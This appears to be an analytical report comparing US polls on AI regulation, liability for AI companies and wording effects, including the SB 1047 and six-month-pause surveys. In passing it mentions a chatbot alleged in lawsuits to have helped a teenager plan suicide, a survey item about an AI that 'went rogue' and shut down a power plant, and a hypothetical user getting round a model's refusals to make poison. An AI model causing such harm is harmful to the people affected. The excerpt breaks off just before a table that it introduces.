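Republicans gave almost opposite answers to the two questions. Respondents had just said whether they trusted technology companies and whether those companies had too much influence, which may have made them more supportive of regulating AI. But YouGov also found that 77% of Republicans wanted more AI regulation.

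In a June and July 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 68% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. Among Democrats, 80% said too little, compared with 58% of Republicans. Annenberg uses a probability-based panel, so the large majorities in favour of regulation do not come only from opt-in samples.

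In a May Fox News poll of registered voters, reported by Balara, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent. Calling the matter urgent doesn't necessarily mean wanting more rules, since someone who wants Congress to override strict state laws could also call it urgent. Voters were clearer about priorities, with 80% saying regulation should put protecting the public interest first and 19% saying it should put promoting innovation first. The share choosing the public interest was 66% among voters under 30 and 88% among those aged 65 and over.

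In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal in the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. About half gave promoting innovation that rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Labow reported that people in different parties gave similar answers on human control, workers and innovation, but differed more on the environment and on competition with other countries.

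People rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important without choosing between them. The goals also don't specify what the government should do. A person could want the government to keep AI under human control by passing safety laws, funding research, or keeping AI out of the military.

### Eight questions about federal oversight

AIPI's June 2026 poll had eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Five were forced choices, and three were support/oppose questions with an argument on each side.

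| Format | Choice or proposal | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | Democrats for oversight | Republicans for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
| Forced choice | Focus on safety review, or on helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
| Forced choice | Formal review before release, or action mainly after problems occur | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
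| Forced choice | Required government review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| Forced choice | Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |
| Support/oppose | A bill making companies run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| Support/oppose | A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Support/oppose | Testing by government experts for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |

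Question format by itself seems to have made little difference. Support averaged 68% in the forced choices and 65% in the support/oppose questions. Without the question about no regulation, the forced-choice average falls to 66%. Review before release had 65% support as a single proposal and 65% to 69% when respondents had to choose between it and an alternative.

The alternative offered to respondents mattered more. Mandatory standards and government-led standards are nearly the same policy, yet their results differ by 16 points. The alternative to mandatory standards was no regulation, which 8% chose. The alternative to government-led standards was standards that companies would write and check themselves, which 24% chose. Self-regulation offers at least some prospect of safety, so it attracts people who would never choose to have no rules. The 16-point gap is therefore poor evidence that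 voters prefer one kind of standard to the other.

The 12-point gap in support between the safety-testing bill and the proposal for testing by government experts more likely reflects the rules themselves. The bill would require companies to run the tests, while the other proposal would have the government run them with the companies' cooperation. Both questions included a warning about government power and slower development, so that argument alone does not explain the gap. Voters may prefer the government to impose duties on AI companies rather than examine the models itself. Other differences in wording could also have contributed, such as the claim that the bill would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology.

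Introductory arguments can also have a large effect. When Demand Progress asked whether developers should have to meet minimum national safety standards or decide for themselves whether their models were safe enough, 86% chose national standards and 7% chose letting developers decide. AIPI offered a similar choice, and 62% chose government-led standards while 24% chose company-led ones. But AIPI first told voters that some officials and industry leaders think AI companies understand the technology best, whereas Demand Progress gave no argument for leaving the decision to developers. AIPI's second option also had companies following standards of their own.

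AIPI found similar support for several other measures, including cybersecurity requirements for AI companies (70%), protection for whistleblowers (69%) and limits on sharing AI technology with adversaries (64%). Working with other countries on shared safety standards was less popular, with 55% in favour and 26% opposed. AIPI had told respondents about the objection that such agreements could slow American companies while China carried on without restrictions. In the Fox News poll in May, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% wanted it to act independently.

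### Support after hearing both sides

Most people have never thought about whether the government should audit a bank's software, so the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, briefs respondents before asking their opinion. Experts from each side of the debate review the briefing and the arguments.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the full questionnaire for the group's second AI survey, which took about 20 minutes. Respondents first read about AI's abilities, its benefits and concerns about it, and then about a proposal to test AI programs before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government or an independent body would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use.

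Next, respondents read ten arguments, alternating for and against the proposal, and rated how convincing each was. They read the proposal again and rated it from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Finally, they said whether they favoured or opposed it.

Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each of the five arguments for testing at least somewhat convincing, compared with between 59% and 69% for each of the five against. For example, 64% were at least somewhat convinced by the argument that the private sector can deal with risks faster than the government, and 60% by the argument that the government should step in only when there is clear evidence of a problem. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

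People who find both sides convincing may have mixed feelings, or may be agreeing with whatever they read. The arguments for testing seem to have been more persuasive, since between 33% and 47% found each of them very convincing, compared with 19% to 25% for each argument against. Steven Kull, director of the Program for Public Consultation, concluded that the public is wary of regulation but more wary of AI without constraints, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

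The Program for Public Consultation used the same method in its first survey, in February 2024. *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported the results from 3,610 registered voters. The 2025 survey covered 1,202 adults. Both samples came from opt-in panels.

| Proposal for AI that makes important decisions | 2024, all | 2025, all | Republicans, 2024 to 2025 | Democrats, 2024 to 2025 |
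|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 81% | 79% | 76% to 84% | 88% to 81% |
| Government audits of programs already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% to 82% | 82% to 78% |
| Disclosure to the government of how companies trained the AI | 72% | 74% | 67% to 77% | 81% to 76% |

In the 2024 Maryland survey, 74% also supported a new federal agency for AI, and 77% supported an international agency to inspect large AI projects. Only 51% preferred international coordination in the Fox News poll, but respondents there could choose independent American action instead. The Maryland respondents could only favour or oppose the international agency, and they read arguments about it first.

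These surveys are good evidence that people still support regulation after hearing serious counterarguments, but 79% probably overstates the enthusiasm for testing. Only 70% rated the proposal above 5, so at least 9 points of the 79% came from people who found it just tolerable or worse. Respondents had no "not sure" option in the final question. No comparison group answered without a briefing, so the results do not show whether the briefing raised or lowered support. Unlike AIPI's questions, these proposals mainly concern software that banks, employers and insurers use, not the most powerful AI models.

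### State or federal rules

Congress has considered several proposals to block, or preempt, state AI laws, including a ten-year block in a budget bill in the spring of 2025. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, polled 1,022 voters about the ten-year block with the firm Echelon Insights. *Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) reported that 59% of voters opposed it. Among Republicans, 50% opposed it and 31% supported it. In the same poll, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

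The release also reported that 81% agreed "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but that figure is less useful because the statement included no argument for the block. *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, reported opposition to a later attempt that would have put preemption into the annual defence bill. The institute had also found opposition in two earlier surveys.

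Industry polls seem to show the opposite. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the polling company Morning Consult ran for an association of technology executives, asked 1,978 registered voters in November whether they preferred one national policy on AI development or 50 states each imposing their own. They chose a national policy by 71% to 29%. After they read a series of statements, nearly all of them against separate state rules, the split was 75% to 25%. TechNet's *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* reported a similar result from a June 2025 poll.

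Demand Progress polled likely voters in the same week of November and found that 34% wanted a single national standard that states could not add to, while 53% preferred a national minimum with states free to go further. TechNet had not offered that second option or let respondents say they were unsure. Many people who preferred a national minimum would probably have chosen TechNet's national policy over a patchwork of 50 policies. The Demand Progress poll was also biased, because this question came after several that presented preemption as a plan by Donald Trump and Republicans in Congress.

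TechNet's summary also changed the meaning of one result by leaving out the word "national". In the survey, 68% agreed that state and local authorities may lack the necessary knowledge and should not set "national security standards" for AI. Without that word, the result reads as if 68% opposed any state security standards. Someone who wants their state to protect children from chatbots could still agree that states should not set national security standards.

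AIPI's June 2026 poll offered voters a middle position, letting states regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, and 50% chose it. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, 16% would not let states regulate AI, and 14% were not sure. AIPI combined the 50% and the 20% and reported that 70% want states to keep some authority. But a supporter of national rules could just as fairly combine the 50% and the 16% and report that 66% would not have states regulate once Congress has acted.

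When Annenberg asked in February and March 2026 who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% were not sure. Most people seem to want federal rules, but they object to stopping states from regulating AI before those rules exist.

### Doubts about who would enforce the rules

A May CBS News poll of 2,064 adults found that 6% thought government policy would certainly make sure people use AI appropriately, and 26% thought it probably would. Another 47% said it probably would not, and 20% said it certainly would not. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) described Republicans as generally divided on the question. Among Democrats, 80% doubted that government policy would do so.

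This doubt may come from a belief that officials are doing too little, which is a reason to want more regulation. The party results fit that explanation, since Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans in the CBS poll and more likely in Annenberg's poll to say that the government had done too little.

Most people do not trust technology companies to regulate themselves. In the Demand Progress poll, 12% trusted technology companies to give safety enough priority when developing AI, and 70% did not. Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside the government and the industry were picked by 48%, and a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration by 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list.

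The 33% who chose a new agency in Navigator's poll and the 74% who supported creating one in the 2024 Maryland survey were answering different questions. People can support an agency without ranking it among the three bodies they trust most, and a new agency could employ the independent experts whom Navigator's respondents preferred.

Many people want companies involved in regulating AI, despite public distrust of them. In a Fox News poll in May, 54% of voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for state governments. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare et al., 2025) found that Californians wanted industry to help develop safety guidelines, but also wanted the government to make companies test their most advanced systems and explain how they would prevent harm.

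Neither political party has a clear advantage on the issue. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Thirty-one percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would do better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Because nearly all respondents chose a party, the Fox figures don't show how many voters have little faith in either.

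### Whether distrust of government reduces support

A pollster could test the effect of distrust by asking all respondents the same question but warning a random half about government power. None of these pollsters did, but two of the surveys provide indirect evidence.

The most convincing of the five arguments against testing in the Maryland questionnaire was that testing would give "Federal bureaucrats excessive power" and let them build their own political bias into AI. 69% of respondents found this argument at least somewhat convincing. Since 79% favoured the proposal, at least 48% (69 + 79 − 100) must have favoured it despite finding the argument at least somewhat convincing.

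All three of AIPI's support/oppose questions included a warning about government control or influence, and 59% to 71% of respondents still supported oversight. Average support among Democrats was 74% in the forced-choice questions, which had no such warning, and 64% in the questions with one. Republican support averaged 65% without the warning and 68% with it. Democrats may have taken the warning more seriously because Trump was president, but the questions also covered different rules, so the warning may not explain the difference.

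The Maryland surveys show a similar shift over time. Between 2024, under President Biden, and 2025, under Trump, support for the three proposals on decision-making AI rose by 8 to 10 points among Republicans and fell by 4 to 7 points among Democrats. Overall support changed by no more than two points. The switch from polling registered voters to polling all adults may account for some of this, but the pattern is consistent with people being more comfortable with regulation when their own party would carry it out.

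Demand Progress found that naming a politician can also affect opinion on state AI laws. When the question didn't mention Trump, 30% of Democrats said states should not be able to make their own AI laws. After reading that the bill to block those laws came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, only 15% of Democrats wanted their party's leaders to support it.

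## Support for holding AI companies liable

In most polls, between 60% and 90% of Americans want AI companies to be liable, but hardly any of the questions describe a rule that a court could apply. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm that has already happened, whereas safety rules set out what a company must do before it releases a model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argued that the prospect of paying may also make companies more careful beforehand.

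### What a liability question has to settle

A complete poll question would specify who pays, for what harm, and whether the injured person must prove the company was at fault. The payer could be the developer that trained the model, the business that deploys it in a product, or the user. The two main rules on fault are negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm, and strict liability, under which it pays even if it was careful.

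The difference between negligence and strict liability matters most when a user deliberately misuses a model. Suppose a company tests its model thoroughly and trains it to refuse questions about weapons, but a man spends weeks getting round the safeguards and makes a poison with its help. The company would probably owe his victims nothing under negligence, but would have to compensate them under a strict rule that covered misuse. Someone who says "AI companies should be liable" could favour either outcome.

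Someone who supports holding AI companies liable may not want the law to change. Americans can already sue a business for negligence, though courts have yet to decide how much care AI developers owe the public, according to The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*. No American state has made companies strictly liable for AI products, but the European Union will do so for products released from 9 December 2026, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

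Companies have disputed who should be liable for harm from AI, as well as when. Meta argued that many businesses help build an AI system, so the developer should not necessarily be held responsible for what it does. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared AI to an electric motor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. The Argument replied that most people use a model through its developer's own website or app, which makes the responsible company easy to identify.

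### AIPI's polls of 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reported that 73% thought AI companies should be liable for "harms from technology they create", while 11% thought they should not. The phrase suggests developers, but it doesn't specify whether a company must be at fault or which harms count, which could range from a lost job to a death.

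AIPI next polled voters on the subject in February 2024, after a robocall in a faked voice of President Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary. *Poll*, the press release for the survey of 1,103 voters, opens by saying that more than 80% would hold the voice company ElevenLabs liable, but its list of key results gives a much lower figure.

| Who or what the question was about | For liability | Against |
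|---|---|---|
| Companies whose models people use to make fake political content | 84% | 4% |
| Developers, when people use AI content for scams and political deception | 75% | Not listed |
| A law making companies liable for political deepfakes | 70% | 13% |
| A company whose model helped an individual create a virus | 67% | 13% |
| ElevenLabs, for the New Hampshire robocall | 66% | 14% |

The 66% figure is probably correct, and the opening seems to have applied the result about companies in general to ElevenLabs. As AIPI describes it, the robocall question named the company and the incident but didn't specify whether ElevenLabs had to have been careless to be liable, or whether the person behind the call should also pay. It is also unclear who would receive the money, since a voter who stayed home has no obvious financial loss.

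Support was 18 points lower for ElevenLabs than for companies in general. Some respondents may never have heard of ElevenLabs, and others may have blamed the caller more once they had a real case in mind. Either way, more people agree with a broad principle than would apply it to a particular company.

The virus question is closest to the poisoner case, because it involves a user doing something dangerous with a model. But AIPI's description doesn't mention safeguards, so respondents could have imagined a company that had none. AIPI also describes the 13% in two ways, once as people who would hold "just the individual" liable and once as those who would not hold the company liable.

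### Harm to children and the right to sue

Recent polls have focused on children and chatbots, which are also the subject of several lawsuits. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan it. Rinkerman reports in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* that Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hanson (2026) reported in *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* that by April 2026, 25 states were considering laws to expose AI companies to civil claims if they failed to protect chatbot users, and three had passed such protections.

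Support was highest in a September 2025 YouGov survey of 2,000 adults, described in the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*. In that survey, 90% agreed that parents should be able to sue an AI company when its products "contributed to" a child's suicide, sexual exploitation, addiction or psychosis, including 95% of Kamala Harris voters and 88% of Trump voters.

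A right to sue only lets the family take a case to court, so a respondent could agree with the statement and still expect the family to lose unless it proved carelessness. The statement also came without a counterargument, and the four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree," included no neutral option. Only two of the 2,000 respondents gave no opinion.

Other polls on AI companies' liability for suicides have found less support. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, January 2026) found that 70% of voters wanted penalties for a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. DOAR (2026), a litigation consulting firm, surveyed 1,010 people eligible for jury service, and two thirds said companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide.

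Support was 20 points lower in Toscano and Stone's survey, even though "convinced" describes a worse act than "contributed to". The consequence for the company probably explains some of the gap. Toscano and Stone's chart refers to "major financial fines or penalties", and fines usually go to the government, while a successful lawsuit compensates the family. But their text describes the result as support for holding companies "liable". On a broader question in the same survey, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harms to children.

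Part of this support is for protecting children, whether or not through lawsuits. National Parents Union's *NPU POLL* (2026) found that 86% of parents wanted the law to require chatbots to warn minors before showing content on subjects such as violence or self-harm, and 85% wanted chatbots to alert parents to some dangerous questions. Neither proposal involves a lawsuit, yet support for them was close to support for suing. But the Institute for Family Studies also found 90% agreement that AI companies should have a legal duty to act in users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do for their patients and clients. That question did not mention children, so concern for them cannot be the only reason support is so high.

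### Shields from lawsuits

In 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for catastrophic harm. A company would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). A company that was merely careless could therefore avoid liability. OpenAI endorsed the bill in April but told the state senate in May that it did not support the liability protection, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress (Fortune, 2026).

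In Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that opposed SB 3444's liability shield, said that 90% of people in its Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. This is weak evidence about the bill itself because the quotation gives neither the exact question nor the sample, and because an exemption sounds broader than SB 3444, which would still allow lawsuits over reckless conduct.

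In September 2025, Demand Progress asked 1,700 registered voters to choose between two positions on AI companies' liability. Sixty-two percent said people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" should be able to hold "AI developers and/or deployers" liable for damages. Twenty percent said Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". The other 18% were unsure.

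Mentioning a weapon made the liability shield sound alarming, so neutral wording might have won it more support. Still, 62% is among the lowest results for liability in these polls, probably because respondents were offered an alternative and could say they were unsure. The options also described different harms, so a voter who wanted compensation for bad financial advice, but not for a terrorist's misuse of a model, had no suitable answer.

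### Few polls separate negligence from strict liability

None of the polls includes a direct question about whether a company should be liable for harm even if it was careful. The Future of Life Institute came closest in February 2026, when it asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two positions. The first was that people and companies that build AI "must be responsible for harms it causes", with even stronger responsibility in high-stakes areas. The second was that accountability should "focus on real negligence and fraud", because sweeping liability would make developers afraid to release products and drive innovation elsewhere. Respondents chose the first by 72% to 15%.

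The large majority for the first position doesn't establish support for strict liability, because that position doesn't specify that careful companies must pay. It also includes clear safety standards, real oversight and honest reporting of failures, while the second includes light oversight and legal protection for builders who act in good faith. A voter who wanted both strong oversight and a negligence rule would have had to give up one of them.

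The table shows what other questions specified.

| Poll | Support | Who would pay | For what harm | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, September 2023 | 73% | Companies that create AI | Any | Not mentioned |
| AIPI, February 2024 | 67% | Company that made the model | A user's virus | Not mentioned |
| Institute for Family Studies, September 2025 | 90%, for a right to sue | An AI company | Serious harm to a child | Not mentioned |
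| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 62% | Developers, deployers or both | Results of faulty recommendations | A fault in the AI's output, but not necessarily carelessness |
| The Argument, 2025 | 79% | Companies | Results of following a chatbot's advice | Not mentioned |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 73% | Developers and deployers | Not specified | Defects, false claims about abilities or inadequate safety controls |

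The last row is the most specific about what a company must have done wrong, but it mixes the two rules. A company can sell a defective product without being careless, but inadequate safety controls usually suggest carelessness.

Many people probably do not distinguish between making companies liable for any harm and making them liable only when they fall below a standard of care. In The Argument's poll, 79% said companies should definitely or probably be liable if following a chatbot's advice led to harm, which sounds like the stricter rule. But 75% also said chatbots that give medical advice should meet the legal standards of licensed professionals, and doctors are generally liable for falling below their profession's standard of care, not for every bad result. At least 54% of respondents (79 + 75 − 100) must have given both answers.

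### Dividing the blame

People who agree that a company should be liable may still disagree about how large its share of the liability should be. Nguyen and colleagues measured that share more directly by having 199 people, recruited online, act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about harm involving AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of business data, and divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked participants to divide it again without the AI.

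At first, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the blame in at least one story. One participant assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The participant later assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company, 45% to the user and none to the AI. If the AI's share had all gone to the company, the company would have ended with 55%.

When participants had blamed the AI, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user 73% of the time. In many cases, they had just scaled up everyone's share in proportion. The victim or user received more than a proportional increase 27% of the time. The sample was small and did not represent the public, but the results show that people who see an AI system as responsible don't necessarily want its owner to pay for everything it did.

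### Why liability polls well

Liability may be popular partly because the questions make it easy to support. They usually describe an injured person and a company, so the respondent has someone to blame. They don't involve a new government agency, and they rarely mention a cost to the respondent.

Liability could make chatbots less useful. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that companies facing lawsuits over suicides will make chatbots end conversations or recommend a crisis line even when nobody has mentioned suicide. The Argument supports liability but warns that people could lose useful medical advice, since chatbots have saved lives by telling people to go to an emergency room. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 72% of voters chose broad responsibility even after being warned about slower innovation, but that is a less personal loss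 than a chatbot refusing to discuss a child's fever.

The fact that liability requires no new agency explains less of its support. If that were a major attraction, liability should be more popular than government oversight, but in the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% agreed with liability and 72% with independent safety standards and rigorous oversight. In Demand Progress's September 2025 survey, 79% of registered voters said companies should have to prove their systems are safe before release. That was 17 points more than chose liability, though the safety question offered only yes, no or unsure as answers.

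Another explanation is that people already believe companies should be held responsible for their products and apply that belief to AI. Toscano and Stone's survey of almost 6,200 people gives this some support because respondents judged five kinds of harm.

| What the AI did | Support for penalising the company |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
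| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Support for liability was 27 points lower for bad study help than for the most serious cases, which suggests that people did not simply want to punish AI companies. Support was almost the same in the terrorist and power plant cases, although only the terrorist case involves a user with bad intentions. Many people apparently don't think a user's guilt excuses the company. But respondents weren't told whether the company had taken precautions, and people who had never thought about product liability could have given the same answers by judging only how serious each harm was.

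A split-sample experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Pollsters could describe the poisoner to everyone, but tell a random half that the company had ignored warnings and the other half that it had taken every reasonable precaution. They could also tell some respondents that liability would make chatbots refuse more medical questions, and ask others about a power tool instead of an AI model. If people have a settled belief about makers, their answers should be similar for the tool and the model, and should change little when they learn about the added refusals.

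## How question wording changes the answers

In early August 2024, one poll found that Californians supported SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by 65% to 25%. A week later, another poll found that they opposed it by 46% to 28%. The two pollsters had described the bill very differently, and opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in a week.

SB 1047 is the clearest case of wording changing a poll result on AI policy, because it was the subject of four polls within ten weeks. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran one in July and one in early August. It announced the July results in the press release *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. The firm Bold Decision ran the poll that found opposition (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The California Chamber of Commerce, a business association, promoted that result just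 before lawmakers' final votes, according to The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the September poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill.

| Poll, 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose | Neither | Lead for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 | 59% | 20% | 22% | 39 points |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 40 points |
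| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 1,005 | 28% | 46% | 26% | −18 points |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 | 62% | 25% | 13% | 37 points |

All four polls interviewed people online. The widest margin of error was 5.2 points, so chance cannot explain Bold Decision's result. The other three polls had similar results. Support rose by six points between AIPI's first two polls, but opposition rose by five, so the lead hardly changed. Fewer people were undecided in August.

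### What each pollster told voters

| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | AIPI with Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Companies developing advanced AI | "Small startup companies" | Developers of large AI models |
| What they would have to do | Run safety tests | Carry out "orders from state bureaucrats" | Adopt safety protocols, undergo audits and certify compliance |
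| Penalty | Liability for catastrophic harm, if they had not taken proper precautions | Fines of possibly tens of millions of dollars | Civil lawsuits by the state attorney general |
| New state body | Not mentioned | An agency to decide how companies can develop AI | A board to regulate large models |
| Argument for | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
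| Argument against | Red tape would harm innovation, drive companies away and hurt small developers | Companies would leave, taking jobs and investment | Power would concentrate in fewer companies, and open-source AI would suffer |
| Last argument before the question | Against | Against | For |

Bold Decision did not tell its respondents that the bill was about safety. They read about fines, bureaucrats and departing companies, and were then asked for their view "given everything you just read". The description was also misleading about who would pay. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, which was more than any known model was then estimated to have cost. The attorney general could sue only if a model had caused harm or was an imminent threat to public safety, and only if the developer had ignored its own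 safety plan or fallen short of the industry's best practices.

A Chamber spokeswoman defended the question, saying that its language about penalties came directly from the bill. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the question a "push poll question" about "a made-up bill". (A push poll is an attempt to spread an opinion while pretending to measure it.) Wiener had an obvious interest in discrediting the result, but the comparison of texts mostly supports him.

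The previous question may also have lowered support. Bold Decision told respondents that AI could bring California, a state of about 39 million people, $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. It then asked about a bill that might drive investment and jobs away. AIPI's July survey and the joint poll both asked about the bill first.

Bold Decision offered "neutral" as an answer, and 26% chose it. That explains little of the gap, because 22% of AIPI's July respondents chose "not sure". Among people who took a side, 62% opposed the bill in Bold Decision's poll and 25% opposed it in AIPI's. The neutral answers also made a majority hard to reach, which weakens one co-sponsor's point that even such a leading question had failed to produce a majority against the bill.

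AIPI's July wording had flaws of its own. Its version of the case against the bill included an accusation that supporters were "fear mongering", which may have made opponents sound unreasonable. AIPI also left out the new state office that would oversee developers. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) shows that only 53% supported this office when AIPI asked about it separately, the lowest figure for any of the eight provisions listed. But support for the bill was no lower in the joint poll, which did mention a new state board.

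A supporter of the bill could leave out the other side too. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports a YouGov poll of 1,136 registered voters nationwide. The question described safety tests, the disasters they might prevent and the "reasonable safeguards" companies would have to add, but gave no argument against the bill. It found 78% in support and 12% opposed, with support 16 points higher than in the joint poll. Some of that difference may come from polling the whole country instead of California, but leaving out the bill's drawbacks probably accounts for much of it.

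### State or federal action

The pollsters also disagreed about whether Californians wanted their state to act at all.

| Poll, 2024 | For California or the states | For the alternative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 57%: California should lead on regulating AI | 16%: California should avoid harsh regulations | 27% |
| Bold Decision, August | 25%: AI policy is best addressed at state level | 51%: it is best addressed at federal level | 24% |
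| AIPI with Ball, September | 47%: California should lead if Congress remains inactive | 34%: only the federal government should regulate | 19% |

AIPI's July question did not mention the federal government, so it could not show whether people preferred state or federal rules. Bold Decision asked where policy was best made, while the joint poll asked what California should do if Congress did nothing. A voter who wanted a federal law but wanted California to act in the meantime would have chosen the federal government in Bold Decision's poll and California in the joint one. Many people seem to hold that view, since half of the likely voters in AIPI's national poll of June 2026 wanted states to regulate AI until Congress does.

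The same argument produced similar contradictions in November 2025, when Congress was considering whether to block state AI laws.

| Poll, November 2025 | What respondents considered | For state laws | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | Adding a provision to a military spending bill that would "block states from regulating" AI | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Demand Progress | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 52% | 35% | 12% |
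| Demand Progress | Including the block in the defence bill, after an argument from each party | 48% | 30% | 21% |
| TechNet | One national policy, or 50 states each mandating their own | 29% | 71% | Not offered |

Most people objected when the Institute for Family Studies asked about taking a power away from the states, and most also objected when TechNet asked about having 50 sets of rules. The same voters could hold both views. Neither group asked what people would want if Congress blocked state laws without passing a national law, although that was a large part of the dispute.

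### What the joint poll settles

The joint poll gives reason to trust AIPI's own questions on SB 1047, since the bill's lead was almost the same in all three. It also suggests that Bold Decision's result was an outlier caused by the wording of its question.

Comparing the polls does not show which part of Bold Decision's text mattered most, because the fines, the bureaucrats, the missing safety tests and the question about jobs all differed at once, and different people answered each poll. A pollster could separate these effects only by assigning the wordings to respondents at random.

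It also doesn't show that support was firm. The AI Policy Institute reported that after the same respondents were given a longer set of arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, 48% sided with supporters and 33% with critics. The lead had fallen from 37 points to 15. Among Democrats, 68% supported the bill on the first question, but only 50% sided with its supporters on the last. The critics named in that question included Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former speaker of the House, and the supporters included Elon Musk. The question also included new arguments, so the names may not account for the whole drop, but a real campaign would have exposed voters to many such names and arguments.

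Finally, respondents had read a description of more than 100 words. Most voters never read that much about a state bill, so the 62% figure estimates what Californians would have thought in September 2024 after a short, reasonably fair briefing, not what they already thought.

### A controlled test on the six-month pause

Separate polls differ in date and sample as well as wording, so comparing them leaves some doubt about whether the wording changed the answers. A split-sample experiment removes most of that doubt by randomly assigning different wordings to people in the same sample. YouGov ran one in April 2023 on the six-month pause in AI development that the Future of Life Institute's open letter had just proposed.

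YouGov first asked about the pause in its large poll of 3 April. The question quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks" and said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it, but did not mention anyone who disagreed. According to YouGov (2023), 69% supported a pause, 41% strongly and 28% somewhat. Critics complained that the question was one-sided, so YouGov tested it in its second poll, of 1,000 people. A random third got the original wording, and another third got a question that did not mention the letter. For the remaining third, YouGov added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

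The last row of this table comes from *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), the report on Rethink Priorities' April survey.

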